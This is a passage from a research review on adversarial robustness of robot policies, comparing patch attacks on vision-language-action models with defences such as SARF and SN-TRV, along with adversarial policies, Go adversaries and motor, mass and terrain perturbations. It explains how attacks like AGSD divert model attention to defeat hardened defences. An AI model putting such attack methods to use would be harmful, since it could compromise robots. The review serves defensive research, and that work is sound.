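Xu and colleagues also tested their hardened OpenVLA against two older patch attacks that it had not trained on. UADA looks for a patch that makes the robot's action differ as much as possible from the correct one. UPA does the same, but only for the three numbers that set the direction the hand moves. The table gives success rates before and after hardening.

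| LIBERO tasks | EDPA (trained on) | UPA (held out) | UADA (held out) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 0.0% → 60.6% | 0.9% → 53.4% | 1.1% → 34.6% |
| Object | 0.0% → 41.4% | 7.9% → 56.1% | 7.5% → 41.2% |
| Goal | 0.0% → 26.1% | 1.1% → 31.7% | 1.4% → 8.4% |
| Long | 0.0% → 8.8% | 0.4% → 13.3% | 0.4% → 2.6% |

The average gain is 36 points against UPA and 19 points against UADA, compared with 34 points against EDPA itself. Robustness transfers to searches with other objectives, but unevenly, and on the Long tasks there was little robustness to transfer.

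Xu and colleagues don't specify whether they optimized new patches against the hardened encoder, which makes the table harder to interpret. For the same defence against EDPA, Zhang and colleagues report 60.4% success on the Goal tasks and 27.6% on the Long tasks, while Xu and colleagues report 26.1% and 8.8%. Zhang and colleagues used patches optimized for the original policy. If Xu and colleagues optimized new ones, that could explain their lower success rates, but neither group discusses the difference.

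The transfer nearly disappears against Attention-Guided Semantic Disruption (AGSD), the attack that reduced success with this defence to 2.8% on the Goal tasks. AGSD comes from *Structure-Aware Robust Fine-Tuning* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2026), a paper by largely the same group as the cross-task study. Inside a VLA, attention weights determine how much each part of the image contributes to the action. AGSD searches for a patch that draws this attention to itself and disrupts the image embeddings. Under AGSD, the hardened OpenVLA succeeded 9.8% of the time on the Spatial tasks, 0.2% on Object and 1.0% on Long. Yet on the Spatial tasks it succeeded almost as often with a patch of random noise (80.6%) as with no patch (82.1%). The defence had made the policy tolerant of patches in general but gave almost no protection against a search with a different objective.

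### Why one defence resists both attacks

The same paper proposes another defence, Structure-Aware Robust Fine-Tuning (SARF), which was effective against both attacks. On the Goal tasks, OpenVLA with SARF succeeded 74.6% of the time under EDPA and 73.0% under AGSD, compared with 79.0% without a patch.

SARF also retrains only the visual encoder and uses the original model on clean images as a teacher, but it constrains more than the embeddings. One part of its training objective keeps the embedding of each image region pointing in the same direction as the teacher's. The most heavily weighted part makes the attention that determines the action match the teacher's, so that the policy attends to the same regions with or without the patch. The remaining part preserves the relations between the image regions that matter for the instruction.

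On the Spatial tasks, the full method succeeds 83.0% of the time under AGSD. Removing only the attention part lowers success to 12.5%, while removing only one of the other two parts lowers it to 62.8% or 64.2%. But attention matching isn't enough by itself, because training on it alone gives 45.6% success under AGSD and lowers success without a patch from 85.6% to 65.3%.

This suggests why SARF might also work against EDPA. Xu and colleagues plotted the attention from the instruction's words to the image and found that EDPA patches also draw this attention, although EDPA's objective doesn't include it. If both attacks succeed partly by diverting attention, a defence that keeps attention in place would weaken both. Matching embeddings under EDPA patches, by contrast, gives little reason to expect robustness to a patch with a different pattern. The explanation is plausible but incomplete, because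 the ablation tests covered only AGSD and random noise.

Zhang and colleagues repeated the search against SARF, optimizing new AGSD patches on the hardened model. Success rates were 83.0%, 85.8%, 73.5% and 43.2% on the Spatial, Object, Goal and Long tasks, 2 to 10 points lower than without a patch. Against UADA and UPA, success averaged 73.2% and 74.0%. These are the best results for any VLA defence in this section, but there are two reasons for caution.

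The paper doesn't specify which patches SARF trained on. If they were AGSD patches, the results against AGSD test only new patches found by repeating the same search, and only the results against other attacks show transfer. The same researchers also designed both the attack and the defence, and they optimised the new patches for the original AGSD objective. An adversary who knew how SARF works might look for a patch that doesn't alter the policy's attention but harms the policy in another way. The paper lists adaptive attacks by third parties as future work.

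The EDPA defence worked better against AGSD on a real robot arm than in simulation. With a printed AGSD patch in view, average success over three tasks was 23.0% for the undefended policy, 40.7% with the EDPA defence and 65.0% with SARF. But this test replayed one printed patch, seen from varying angles and distances, and the attack was weaker than the simulated one, which made the undefended policy fail every time. The EDPA defence may handle a weak attack with a new objective and still fail against a strong one.

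### Defences that move to new tasks but not to new attacks

As described earlier, the change that hardening makes to one policy's encoder can be added to a policy for other tasks. In the same cross-task study, Zhang and colleagues also combined the changes from two sets of tasks, Spatial and Object. A plain average of the two worked worse than the Spatial change alone. The two changes point in almost unrelated directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.094, so averaging them loses much of each. The average has a length of 7.84, while the two changes have a mean length of 10.60.

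Their method, Source-Norm Transferable Robustness Vector (SN-TRV), keeps the direction of the average and restores the lost length:

$$\Delta = \frac{\lVert\Delta_1\rVert + \lVert\Delta_2\rVert}{2}\cdot\frac{\bar\Delta}{\lVert\bar\Delta\rVert}$$

Here Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the two changes in the encoder's weights, and Δ̄ is their average. For these policies, the formula multiplies the average by about 1.35. Doubling the average instead made the policies worse, both with and without patches.

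With SN-TRV, an OpenVLA-OFT policy that had never trained on patches succeeded 95.4% of the time on the Goal tasks and 79.4% on the Long tasks when the researchers replayed old EDPA patches. When they repeated the search, its success rates fell to 81.2% and 46.6%. Policies hardened directly on the same tasks had similar rates, 85.4% and 43.8%, and the difference on the Long tasks is too small to show that either method is better.

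The researchers then moved both defences between OpenVLA policies and tested each against both attacks.

| Defence | Goal, EDPA | Goal, AGSD | Long, EDPA | Long, AGSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| EDPA defence, trained on these tasks | 60.4% | 2.8% | 27.6% | 1.0% |
| EDPA defence, moved from other tasks | 59.2% | 2.0% | 27.4% | 0.8% |
| SARF, trained on these tasks | 74.6% | 73.0% | 46.0% | 43.2% |
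| SARF, moved from other tasks | 72.4% | 71.8% | 44.0% | 43.2% |

A defence loses at most about 2 points when moved to new tasks, and still resists the same attacks. The EDPA defence therefore transfers almost completely to new tasks but hardly at all to AGSD.

SN-TRV also helped on a real arm controlled by π0, where it raised average success under printed EDPA patches from 20.3% to 45.8%. Hardening directly on the same tasks gave 48.5%. However, SN-TRV requires policies that share an architecture and starting weights, and it can lower success when no patch is present. π0's success on the Long tasks, for example, fell from 81.0% to 75.8%.

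### New opponents and new motor disturbances

Repeat searches defeated retrained robot policies well before VLAs existed. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) studied games between two simulated humanoid robots. In one, a runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. The perturbation family is the opposing robot's behaviour, limited by what its body can do. The researchers trained a blocker against a fixed runner for less than 3% as many steps as the runner had trained. The blocker won most of its games without ever standing up. It lay on the ground in odd positions, and the runner fell over without being touched. When the researchers hid the blocker's position from the runner, the runner won 99% of the time, so the blocker had been winning by confusing the runner.

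Retraining the runner against this blocker cut the blocker's win rate from 87% to about 10%. But new blockers trained against the retrained runners won at least as often as the first blocker had originally, so retraining hadn't lowered the highest win rate a blocker could reach. The new blockers lay down in front of the runner and tripped it. They also beat the original runner, so this weakness existed before retraining and the first search had missed it. Gleave and colleagues still see some value in the defence because the new blockers had to make physical contact.

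In a smaller experiment, retraining did protect some policies against a new search for the same kind of perturbation. In *Targeted Query-based Action-Space Adversarial Policies on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Lee, Esfandiari and colleagues (2020) trained adversaries to steer a simulated robot to the wrong destination by adding disturbances to its motor commands. They then fine-tuned five vulnerable policies, each against its own adversary. Three became robust, and new adversaries made little progress against them, but new adversaries still defeated the other two.

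The successful policies issued maximum or minimum motor commands much more often than before. The researchers had already found that, among policies without adversarial training, those with more extreme commands were harder to steer off course. This behavior would help against many disturbances, which may be why it also worked against new adversaries. However, constant full-power commands wear out a real robot's parts, and without an attack, the five fine-tuned policies averaged 9.4 goals per episode, down from 11.5.

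Three policies are a small sample, and a new adversary can fail because its own training went badly. In one of the two environments, only two of the first five adversaries showed signs of learning, even though they attacked unhardened policies. Lee and colleagues reduced this problem by choosing policies that an adversary had already beaten once.

### A different search against walking robots

*Toward Evaluating Robustness of Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Policy* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2023) has the broadest comparison of searches on walking and running robots. In its simulations, an adversary slightly falsifies the robot's observations, and every search has the same budget. One search, SA-RL, trains an adversary only to make the robot fail. The paper's own method, IMAP, adds a bonus for exploration. One of its four versions rewards the adversary for driving the robot into situations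 it hasn't visited before.

The comparison of SA-RL and IMAP uses published policies, including some from ATLA, which alternates between training the robot and training an SA-RL-type adversary. For the ATLA policies, SA-RL nearly repeats the search used in training, while IMAP searches with a different objective. The table gives average total reward per episode under SA-RL, then under the most damaging version of IMAP. Without an attack, the policies in the table score between about 2,600 and 7,100.

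| Robot | Ordinary training | ATLA | Smoothness penalty | ATLA with smoothness penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 80 / 80 | 875 / 639 | 1,826 / 1,282 | 1,585 / 1,536 |
| Walker | 1,253 / 895 | 1,163 / 991 | 3,927 / 3,072 | 3,508 / 2,868 |
| HalfCheetah | 0 / 0 | 1,696 / 1,711 | 2,997 / 2,984 | 4,170 / 4,202 |
| Ant | 351 / 188 | 0 / 0 | 2,698 / 2,643 | 3,125 / 2,611 |

The smoothness penalty discourages large changes in the policy's action when its observations change only slightly. The version that combines the penalty with ATLA also gives the policy a memory.

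IMAP lowers the scores of hardened policies further than SA-RL does, as Zheng and colleagues emphasize, but it also lowers the scores of ordinary policies. Transfer depends on the difference between hardened and ordinary policies' scores. By that measure, the combined method keeps at least 87% of its advantage over ordinary training when the search changes from SA-RL to IMAP. The comparison is slightly biased against the defences, because IMAP had four attempts at each policy and SA-RL had one.

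Adversarial training accounts for only part of this. ATLA alone gave no clear benefit on the Walker or the Ant under either search, while the smoothness penalty alone gave a large benefit on all four robots. The penalty applies to small changes in observation regardless of which search produced them, so there is less reason to expect its benefit to depend on a particular adversary.

### Repeated attack and defence in Go

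One possible remedy is to continue the loop until the adversary finds nothing new. The most thorough test of this is *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024), which studied KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go. KataGo is far stronger than any human but loses to a simple trick in which the opponent lures it into forming a ring of stones and then captures the ring. KataGo's developer had added examples of this trick to its training, after which it never lost to the original adversary. The researchers then trained that adversary further, using 8% as much computation as the defence had, and its win rate rose from zero to 92%.

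The researchers then ran nine rounds in which they trained the program against the latest adversary, then trained a new adversary against the updated program. The final program beat all the earlier adversaries almost every time. But a fresh adversary that had not trained against the intermediate versions won 81% of its games, using less than 5% of the program's training computation. Its win rate fell to 4% when the program used eight times as much search to look ahead before each move. A VLA that maps each image directly to an action cannot look ahead in this way.

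Most of the successful attacks were new versions of the same ring trick, with differences that human players find trivial. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took little computation compared with finding it. Over nine rounds, they used 18 times as much computation to train the adversaries as to train the defences.

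## From pushes and action noise to changes in mass, friction and terrain

A walking robot trained against pushes may later carry a heavier load, cross a slippery floor or lose power in one motor. These are new perturbation families in the same channel, physics. Researchers usually test this kind of transfer in simulation, where they can easily change mass or friction. Many use the same simple bodies: the one-legged Hopper, the two-legged Walker and HalfCheetah, and the four-legged Ant.

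### Forces in training, masses and friction in the test

Pinto and colleagues ran the earliest of these tests to support their claim that modelling errors act like extra forces. In their alternating training, the adversary could push on both of the Walker's feet, on the Hopper's foot, or on the HalfCheetah's torso and feet. Masses and friction stayed at their standard values during training. The researchers then changed the torso's mass, the friction or both, and compared the results with those of policies trained without an adversary.

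The adversarially trained policies earned more reward when either the torso's mass or the friction changed. On the Hopper and the HalfCheetah, they also did better under most combinations of the two. The Hopper's minimax guarantee doesn't cover a heavier torso, but the policies still did better with one. Changes in friction may have been closer to what the policies were trained on. When the Hopper's foot was on the ground, the adversary learned to push in a way that counteracted gravity and reduced friction, which is similar to the effect of a slippery floor.

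It is hard to tell how much of the gain is robustness. Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies per task, and on four of the five tasks the adversarially trained policies also had a higher average reward with no disturbance. A policy that walks better in normal conditions will probably walk better on a slippery floor too. The comparison policies were trained without any perturbations, so the experiment also can't show whether random forces would have helped as much as the adversary's.

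### Whether the search adds anything

Stanton, Fakoor and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Shifting Dynamics During Deployment*, included a random control. Their adversary doesn't apply forces. It acts on the critic, a network that estimates the future reward from each state and action. After a step that ends in state s′ with reward r, the critic normally learns to predict r plus the discounted value of s′. Here it learns to predict

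$$r + \gamma\, Q(s' + \delta,\ a'), \qquad \lVert \delta \rVert \le \varepsilon$$

where Q is the critic's estimate, a′ is the policy's next action, γ is the discount factor and δ is a small shift that the adversary chooses. The critic therefore values each action as if the robot had landed somewhere slightly worse.

The researchers never varied mass or friction in training, but at test time they multiplied the body masses or the friction by a range of factors. Adversarial training improved the Hopper, the Walker and the Ant under both kinds of change, but it didn't help the HalfCheetah or a simulated humanoid. They recommend choosing the largest ε that doesn't noticeably reduce normal performance, which an engineer can check without knowing what will change later. For the HalfCheetah and the humanoid, this rule produced a policy similar to the standard one.

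A simple adversary that computed δ as a linear function of the state and action gave the most consistent gains across all the robots and both kinds of change. It did better than random shifts, so the search helped. It also did better than shifts along the critic's gradient, although gradient attacks are the usual choice for image classifiers. Stanton and colleagues suspect that the gradient often points to states where the critic's estimate is unreliable rather than to states that are bad for the robot.

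In *White-Box Adversarial Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Casper, Hadfield-Menell and Kreiman improved the search in another way, by giving some adversaries more information. Their adversaries disturb the robot's motor commands, and the better-informed ones can also observe the policy's internal activations and the actions it is about to take. The researchers then tested HalfCheetah and Hopper policies without an adversary on 64 combinations of mass and friction. On average, policies trained against the better-informed adversaries outperformed both policies trained without an adversary and policies trained against adversaries that observed only the robot's state. All the adversaries disturbed the same motor commands, so this suggests that a better search can improve transfer to a new family of perturbations.

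*Adversarially Robust Policy Learning* (Mandlekar, Zhu and colleagues, 2017) also reports robustness to changes in mass and friction. The policies in that test had trained with physical parameters between 0.5 and 1.5 times their normal values, so the result doesn't show transfer to a new family of perturbations. Random and adversarial choices of these parameters both made the policies much more robust than ordinary training did, and Mandlekar and colleagues couldn't tell whether the adversarial choices gave a substantial further benefit.

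They also tested policies trained on either adversarial or random disturbances to the state of a pendulum on a cart. During training, they gradually raised the frequency of the disturbances to one step in ten. The adversarially trained policy did better in tests with random disturbances, whatever their frequency. But when adversarial disturbances came more often than one step in ten, the policy trained on random disturbances did better. So at high frequencies, each policy did better on the kind of disturbance it had not trained on. This may be chance, because they trained 15 policies of each type and kept only the one with the best learning curve.

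### Comparing force training with mass randomization

None of these studies compares an adversary that applies forces with domain randomization over the masses used in the test. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Taming the Adversary*, make that comparison on two simulated tasks: balancing a single pendulum on a cart and balancing two linked pendulums. They also propose a new training method. An adversary that is rewarded only for the robot's cost has a reason to push as hard as it can, which can make training unstable. They therefore reward it for the ratio

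$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_k \gamma^k c_k\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_k \gamma^k \lVert w_k \rVert^2\right]}$$

where c_k is the robot's cost at step k and w_k is the adversary's force. A larger force now benefits the adversary only if the cost grows proportionally faster than the square of the force.

For the single pendulum, the adversary could apply a force of up to 2.5 during training. Lee and Lee then removed the adversary and tested the policies with a constant force of up to 6, which is the same kind of perturbation but larger. They also tested 15 combinations of pole mass and cart mass. Only the policy trained with mass randomization had encountered this kind of change before. The table gives average costs over 20 training runs, so lower is better.

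| Training | No change | Force of 6 | Worst mass combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.61 | 28.76 | 19.40 |
| Random masses | 0.78 | 53.59 | 11.78 |
| Random forces | 1.45 | 41.01 | 39.23 |
| Adversary rewarded for cost | 0.59 | 28.48 | 21.85 |
| Adversary rewarded for the ratio | 1.91 | 34.14 | 16.67 |

Training with random masses worked best when the masses changed. Training with an adversary rewarded for cost, as in Pinto and colleagues' method, gave about the same results as ordinary training on both tests. Training on one kind of random perturbation also seemed to hurt performance on the other. Random forces doubled the cost in the worst mass combination, and random masses nearly doubled the cost under a force of 6. Lee and Lee don't report significance tests for these two differences, and their random forces were often larger than the adversary's limit.

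The results on the double pendulum were very different. The ratio method had a lower cost than mass randomization in eight of nine mass combinations, even though mass randomization had trained on that whole range. However, the ratio method was already far ahead with no perturbation. Its cost was 0.08, while the cost was about 13 times as high for mass randomization and about 30 times as high for ordinary training. Much of its advantage under changed masses may therefore come from learning the basic task better, as in Pinto and colleagues' experiments.

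Random forces also worked well here. Their average cost over the nine mass combinations was 1.28, compared with 0.89 for the ratio method, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. The ratio method did badly on only one combination, a light lower link with a heavy upper one, where its cost was 6.17. A method whose adversary occasionally took over the motor command had a cost of 1.65 on that combination.

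The ratio method's advantage also shrank when forces exceeded the training range. With a force of 4, within the adversary's limit of 5, the pendulum fell in 8% of episodes under the ratio method, compared with 54% to 100% under the main alternatives. With a force of 6, it fell in 78% of episodes under the ratio method, compared with 87% to 100% under the alternatives.

### Motor errors that stay fixed and motor errors that change

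A weak or worn motor changes the effect of every command. Ayabe, Kera and Kawamoto (2025), in *Adversarial Fine-Tuning in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control*, studied such errors on the Hopper, HalfCheetah and Ant. They first trained policies on recordings of expert runs, then fine-tuned them in simulation while some motors were faulty. In a faulty episode, the motor for joint i receives the command aᵢ(1 + δᵢ) instead of aᵢ. Each δᵢ stays fixed for the whole episode and has a magnitude of at most 0.3, or 0.5 for the Ant.

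The researchers searched for harmful errors with differential evolution, which repeatedly combines candidates from a group to produce more harmful ones. They compared the policies fine-tuned with these errors to two controls given equal fine-tuning, one with random errors and one with no errors. The table gives scores on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 100 is an expert.

| Robot | Errors in the test | Tuned without errors | Tuned on random errors | Tuned on adversarial errors |
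|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | Random | 78.5 | 95.8 | 89.3 |
| HalfCheetah | Random | 73.4 | 82.7 | 73.8 |
| Ant | Random | 103.4 | 104.6 | 99.6 |
| Hopper | Adversarial | 16.7 | 57.4 | 83.5 |
| HalfCheetah | Adversarial | 41.0 | 51.7 | 55.3 |
| Ant | Adversarial | 32.9 | 56.2 | 91.6 |

Under random errors, the adversarially tuned Hopper scores 89.3 and the Hopper tuned without errors scores 78.5, so the gain from adversarial tuning is about 11 points. The 89.3 should not be compared with the 16.7 that the Hopper tuned without errors scores under attack, which is a different test. For the HalfCheetah and the Ant, the changes under random errors are 0.4 and −3.8 points, too small to distinguish from zero. All three robots scored higher under random errors when tuned on random errors than when tuned adversarially.

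Transfer in the other direction was larger. Tuning on random errors raised scores under adversarial errors by 41, 11 and 23 points, although there was also more room for improvement. Ayabe and colleagues conclude that adversarial tuning makes policies somewhat more stable in general and partly adapts them to the particular errors used in training. The results are consistent with the minimax guarantee, since every adversarially tuned policy scores higher under random errors than under adversarial ones. The guarantee only sets a minimum score under random errors, and other training may give a higher score.

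Both tests use the same family and budget, so the errors are unseen only in that a different procedure selected them. A new search produced the adversarial test errors, but it targeted the policy as it was before fine-tuning. The attack was therefore not adaptive, so the scores in the bottom half of the table may be too high.

Ayabe and colleagues then compared fixed errors with errors that an adversary, working within the same budget, changes at every step using the critic's gradient. This is a larger change for the policy, because a motor that is always 30% too weak behaves differently from one that is too weak at one moment and too strong at the next. The table gives scores before and after 3 million steps of fine-tuning.

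| Robot | Tuned on changing errors, tested on fixed ones | Tuned on fixed errors, tested on changing ones |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 13.7 → 69.6 | 11.8 → 73.0 |
| HalfCheetah | 12.1 → 64.2 | 35.2 → 51.1 |
| Ant | −21.0 → 103.1 | 72.1 → 49.6 |

The Ant is a clear case of negative transfer. After fine-tuning on fixed errors, it scored 130.8 without errors and 118.5 under fixed adversarial errors, but its score under changing errors fell by more than 22 points. That score was also well below its starting level after 1 million and 2 million steps. This test had no control fine-tuned without errors, so some of the fall could come from fine-tuning itself.

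Fixed errors are a small subset of changing errors, which partly explains this asymmetry. Training on changing errors can prepare a policy for fixed ones, but training on fixed errors leaves out most of the changing ones. This explains why the Ant gained little protection from training on fixed errors, but not why it ended up worse than before. Ayabe and colleagues also point out that their method doesn't cover delayed commands or motors that reach their maximum torque, because these faults change the robot's dynamics in other ways.

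### A humanoid robot on real terrain

The evidence discussed so far comes from simulation, but Zhang, Cao and colleagues tested adversarial training on a real Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints (*Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots*, 2025). They are not the group that studied adversarial patches. Their adversary can falsify the robot's readings of its own body and of the height of the ground around it. It can also alter the motor commands, the joint torques and the settings of the controller that turns commands into torques.

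At each step, the adversary also chooses whether to attack, and it is penalized for every attack. The researchers added the penalty because a constant attack can teach a policy to be cautious all the time instead of fixing its weak points. In simulation, the adversary rarely attacked while the robot was on flat ground, but did attack as it was about to step onto stairs. As the budget rose, policies trained against a constant attack lost performance in undisturbed conditions, and they lost more than policies trained with domain randomization.

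The control was unusually good because the domain randomization used the same kinds of perturbation as the adversary, with the same limits. In simulation, the policy trained with domain randomization succeeded 94.4% of the time under random perturbations but never under the adversary's attacks. The adversarially trained policy succeeded 97.4% of the time under random perturbations and 95.7% under attack. Unlike in Ayabe and colleagues' results, adversarial training did slightly better than domain randomization even on random perturbations.

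The researchers then ran both policies 20 times on each of five real terrains.

| Terrain | Domain randomization | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| 30° slopes | 55% | 90% |
| 16 cm stairs | 45% | 85% |
| Gravel | 70% | 90% |
| Sand | 70% | 90% |
| Grass | 80% | 95% |

This is the best evidence in this section that adversarial training can help with physical conditions outside its perturbation set. The simulated terrains were flat ground, slopes, stairs and scattered footholds, so the real slopes and stairs test how well the policy copes with differences between the simulator and reality. Gravel, sand and grass are a stronger test because they were not simulated. With 20 trials per surface, a difference such as 14 successes against 18 could easily be chance. Across these three surfaces, though, the policies succeeded in 44 and 55 of 60 trials, a difference that is much harder to explain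 by chance.

Some of this transfer may occur because the new perturbations act like old ones. The policy trained with domain randomization often tripped on thin ridges where two terrains met, which the robot's height map captured poorly. A ridge missing from the map has much the same effect as a false height reading, and the adversary had produced many of those in training. Similarly, when a foot sinks into sand, the body doesn't move as commanded, which resembles an error in the motor command. Zhang and colleagues didn't remove parts of the adversary to find out which of its attacks helped on which terrain.

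The robot also had to copy a 48-second dance. It lost its balance after 26 seconds when trained with domain randomization, but finished the dance when trained adversarially. This result agrees with the terrain tests but comes from a single routine.

### Payloads, body shapes and other sources of disturbance

A heavier load is one of the most likely changes for a working robot. *ADAPT* (2026) describes a humanoid policy that outperformed a baseline under a 60-newton force on its torso, which was beyond its training range. The policy also adjusted its posture differently from the baseline when it held a 4 kg weight in one hand, a load outside its training distribution. But the policy receives explicit feedback about the disturbing force, which helps it compensate, so these results don't show what an adversary's search would add.

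Changes in body shape may be harder to prepare for by training on other changes. *Dual-Robust Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning Against Dynamics Shifts* (2025) studies policies that learn from recorded data in which the robot's physics differs from the physics in the test. The researchers' method generally held up better than two others under changes to joint movement, changes to body shape and adversarial shifts of the robot's state. When the training data included no changes in body shape, the policy adapted less well to them, which the researchers attribute to that gap in the data. The method isn't adversarial retraining, but the finding suggests that robustness to one change in a robot's physics doesn't automatically extend to another.

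A systematic answer would require training many policies against one source of disturbance and testing them against all the others. Gu, Shi and colleagues (2025) provide software, *Robust Gymnasium*, that could do this. It has more than 60 tasks and can disturb a robot's observations, actions, rewards or environment, either at random or adversarially. Gu, Shi and colleagues note that most robust methods address only one type of disturbance.

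Gu and colleagues' main comparison of robust methods doesn't test transfer between sources of disturbance, because the disturbance in the test was also present in training. One of the methods, ATLA, trains against falsified observations. On a door-opening task where the door's distance and the handle's height varied together, ATLA did less well than a method designed for such linked changes. This hints that a defence against false observations is not the best preparation for a changed scene, but every method had been trained on the changed scenes. With standard reinforcement learning, Gu and colleagues found that a HalfCheetah's performance fell much faster with increasing noise when the noise appeared only in the test than when it was also present in training. The same software could be used to test whether a policy trained to withstand motor errors also withstands false observations or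 a changed body.

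## From one set of object and scene changes to another

A robot's usual movement still works in dimmer light, but the robot needs a different movement if the mug it is reaching for has moved. Retraining might therefore teach a policy either to ignore a change or to adjust to it, and learning to ignore some changes may do little to help it adjust to others.

### Deformed objects

The search in *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation* reshapes an object by moving a few points on its surface while others stay fixed. A deformation model then bends the rest of the surface to fit. A person chooses the points to move, or a vision-language model suggests points whose movement would keep the object realistic but make it harder to handle. The search tries ten versions in simulation, keeps the most harmful, moves a random half of the points again and repeats this for ten rounds. It found shapes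 that made policies fail at grasping household objects, opening drawers and inserting a USB plug.

The retraining experiments covered only the USB task. The researchers fine-tuned one policy on one deformed plug and a second on a different one. They fine-tuned a third policy, which also receives a 3D scan of the scene, on five deformed plugs. All three also kept training on the normal plug. The table gives success rates in simulation before and after fine-tuning.

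| Fine-tuned on | Same deformed plugs | Normal plug |
|---|---|---|
| First deformed plug | 25.0% → 87.8% | 96% → 87.5% |
| Second deformed plug | 45.0% → 93.8% | 96% → 96.0% |
| Five deformed plugs, with 3D scan | 31.3% → 81.3% | 86% → 87.3% |

The first policy lost more than 8 points on the normal plug. With 128 trials per test, that drop is probably not due to chance, although the loss on the real arm was only 5 points.

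As in the real-arm tests described earlier, the policies were tested on the same deformed plugs they had trained on. An easy test of transfer would be to try each policy on the plug the other had trained on. *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation* reports no results from such a test and no new search against the fine-tuned policies.

The outcome of such a test is hard to guess. The two single-plug policies receive the arm's joint angles, the position of its hand and the approximate position of the socket, but nothing about the plug's shape, so they can't learn to recognise a deformed plug by sight. They have to find one motion that works for both plugs, or use their memory of the last few moments to correct the motion after contact. The resulting motion might work for many shapes, or it might fit only one deformation and fail on the next.

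Earlier work came closer to testing this. In 2021, Ren and Majumdar introduced DRAGEN, which learns a generative model of objects and then searches it for versions on which the policy does badly. A limit on the Wasserstein distance keeps these versions close to the original training objects. The policy trains on them, and the cycle repeats. Ren and Majumdar tested grasping on objects from outside the training distribution, not on those the search had generated. They report good results in simulation and better results than domain randomization on a real arm. The test still concerned object shape, so it shows transfer to new shapes but not to a different kind of change.

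### Targets that move during the task

Dong, Luo and colleagues (2026) call the training data in *HyperSim* adversarial, but they draw the disturbances at random, so the method is a form of domain randomization. Their humanoid robot has to move a plug from a deep bin to a neighbouring one. In simulation, when the gripper gets close to the plug, the plug jumps 2 to 20 cm along each horizontal axis and turns to a random angle. A motion planner then generates a recovery, which becomes part of the demonstration. Each demonstration contains at most three jumps.

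The researchers fine-tuned π0 on simulated demonstrations and 35 real ones. In 20 trials of each policy on the real robot, a person suddenly moved the plug while the robot was working. Training with jumps raised first-attempt success from 5 trials (25%) to 12 (60%), and the gripper reached the plug in 16 trials (80%) instead of 6 (30%). The difference in success could just barely be due to chance, but the difference in reaching the plug is much clearer.

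In both training and the test, the disturbance was a target that moved during the attempt. A random generator moved a simulated plug in training, while a human hand moved a real one in the test. Dong and colleagues didn't test other disturbances, such as moving the destination bin or putting an obstacle in the way.

Part of the gain may also come from better reaching in general. Among π0 policies trained only in simulation, adding jumps raised first-attempt success from 45% to 60% even when nobody touched the plug. The ordinary demonstrations mostly placed the plug near the centre of the workspace, while the jumps spread it across the whole area. For the policies in the disturbance test, Dong and colleagues report undisturbed success only for those trained with jumps. For one of these, first-attempt success fell only from 65% to 60% when the plug was moved.

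### One retrained policy on two test suites

Two benchmarks from different groups allow a more demanding comparison, although neither group set out to make it. When Fei and colleagues retrained OpenVLA-OFT on altered scenes, its average success rate on their own suite, LIBERO-Plus, rose from 67.9% to 79.5%. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) reports results for both the retrained policy and the comparison policy on its own separately built suite.

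The newer suite has 22 static changes, which are in place before the robot starts, and 20 runtime changes, which happen while it works, such as an object moving or a camera cutting out. The tests use eight LIBERO tasks, two each from Spatial, Object, Goal and Long. Both policies had already learned these tasks in their normal form, so only the changes were new.

| Test | Comparison policy | Retrained policy |
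|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Plus, average | 67.9% | 79.5% |
| LIBERO-Plus, camera viewpoint | 55.6% | 92.8% |
| *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, no change | 92.5% | 92.1% |
| *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, static changes | 59.3% | 59.2% |
| *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, runtime changes | 64.3% | 63.8% |

The gain of nearly 12 points on the first suite disappears on the second, and a shortage of trials can't explain this. The scores are multiples of one sixtieth, which implies 60 trials for each change in each group of tasks, or more than 5,000 trials per policy on the static changes alone. With that many trials, an average gain of more than about 2 points on these eight tasks would almost certainly have been visible. Eight tasks are a small sample, though, and the result might be different on others.

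The comparison also doesn't directly test adversarial search, because both groups generated their changes without looking for the most harmful ones. An adversary might find more instructive examples, or ones even more specific to one suite.

The averages are equal, but the two policies differ widely on individual changes. When the basket stood in a new place in the Object tasks, the comparison policy succeeded 6.7% of the time and the retrained one 63.3%. A rise of more than 50 points can't come from only one of the two test tasks, so both must have improved. This is transfer to an untrained family, because the task objects were never moved in the retraining data. But in the other three groups of tasks, moving the destination changed the success rate by at most 5 points. When a camera cut out during the Object tasks, the retrained policy succeeded 18.3% of the time and the comparison policy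 70.0%.

### What the retraining data left out

The way Fei and colleagues made their training data may explain some of this. They replayed the recorded actions from normal LIBERO demonstrations in altered scenes and kept the runs that succeeded. Replays rarely succeed if the target has moved, so they didn't change the positions of task objects. The data also contain no changes to the robot's starting pose. The only layout changes are extra objects on the table.

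Keeping only successful replays also removes most scenes in which an extra object blocks the arm. The policy therefore trains on thousands of examples with changes it can ignore, but hardly any in which it must move differently. This fits its results on several of the newer suite's static changes. When the target was in a new position, the comparison policy averaged 47.1% and the retrained one 45.0%. When something restricted the arm's path, both scored about 17%.

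A mismatch between the training and test changes can't be the whole explanation, because the retrained policy also did not improve on some changes that resemble its training data. After retraining, its score fell from 84.6% to 81.3% with irrelevant clutter and from 78.3% to 76.3% with distractors that look like the target, though it rose from 87.9% to 93.8% with changes to the scene's lighting and colours. Two test suites can also use the same word, such as "clutter", for changes that differ in which objects appear, how many there are and where they stand.

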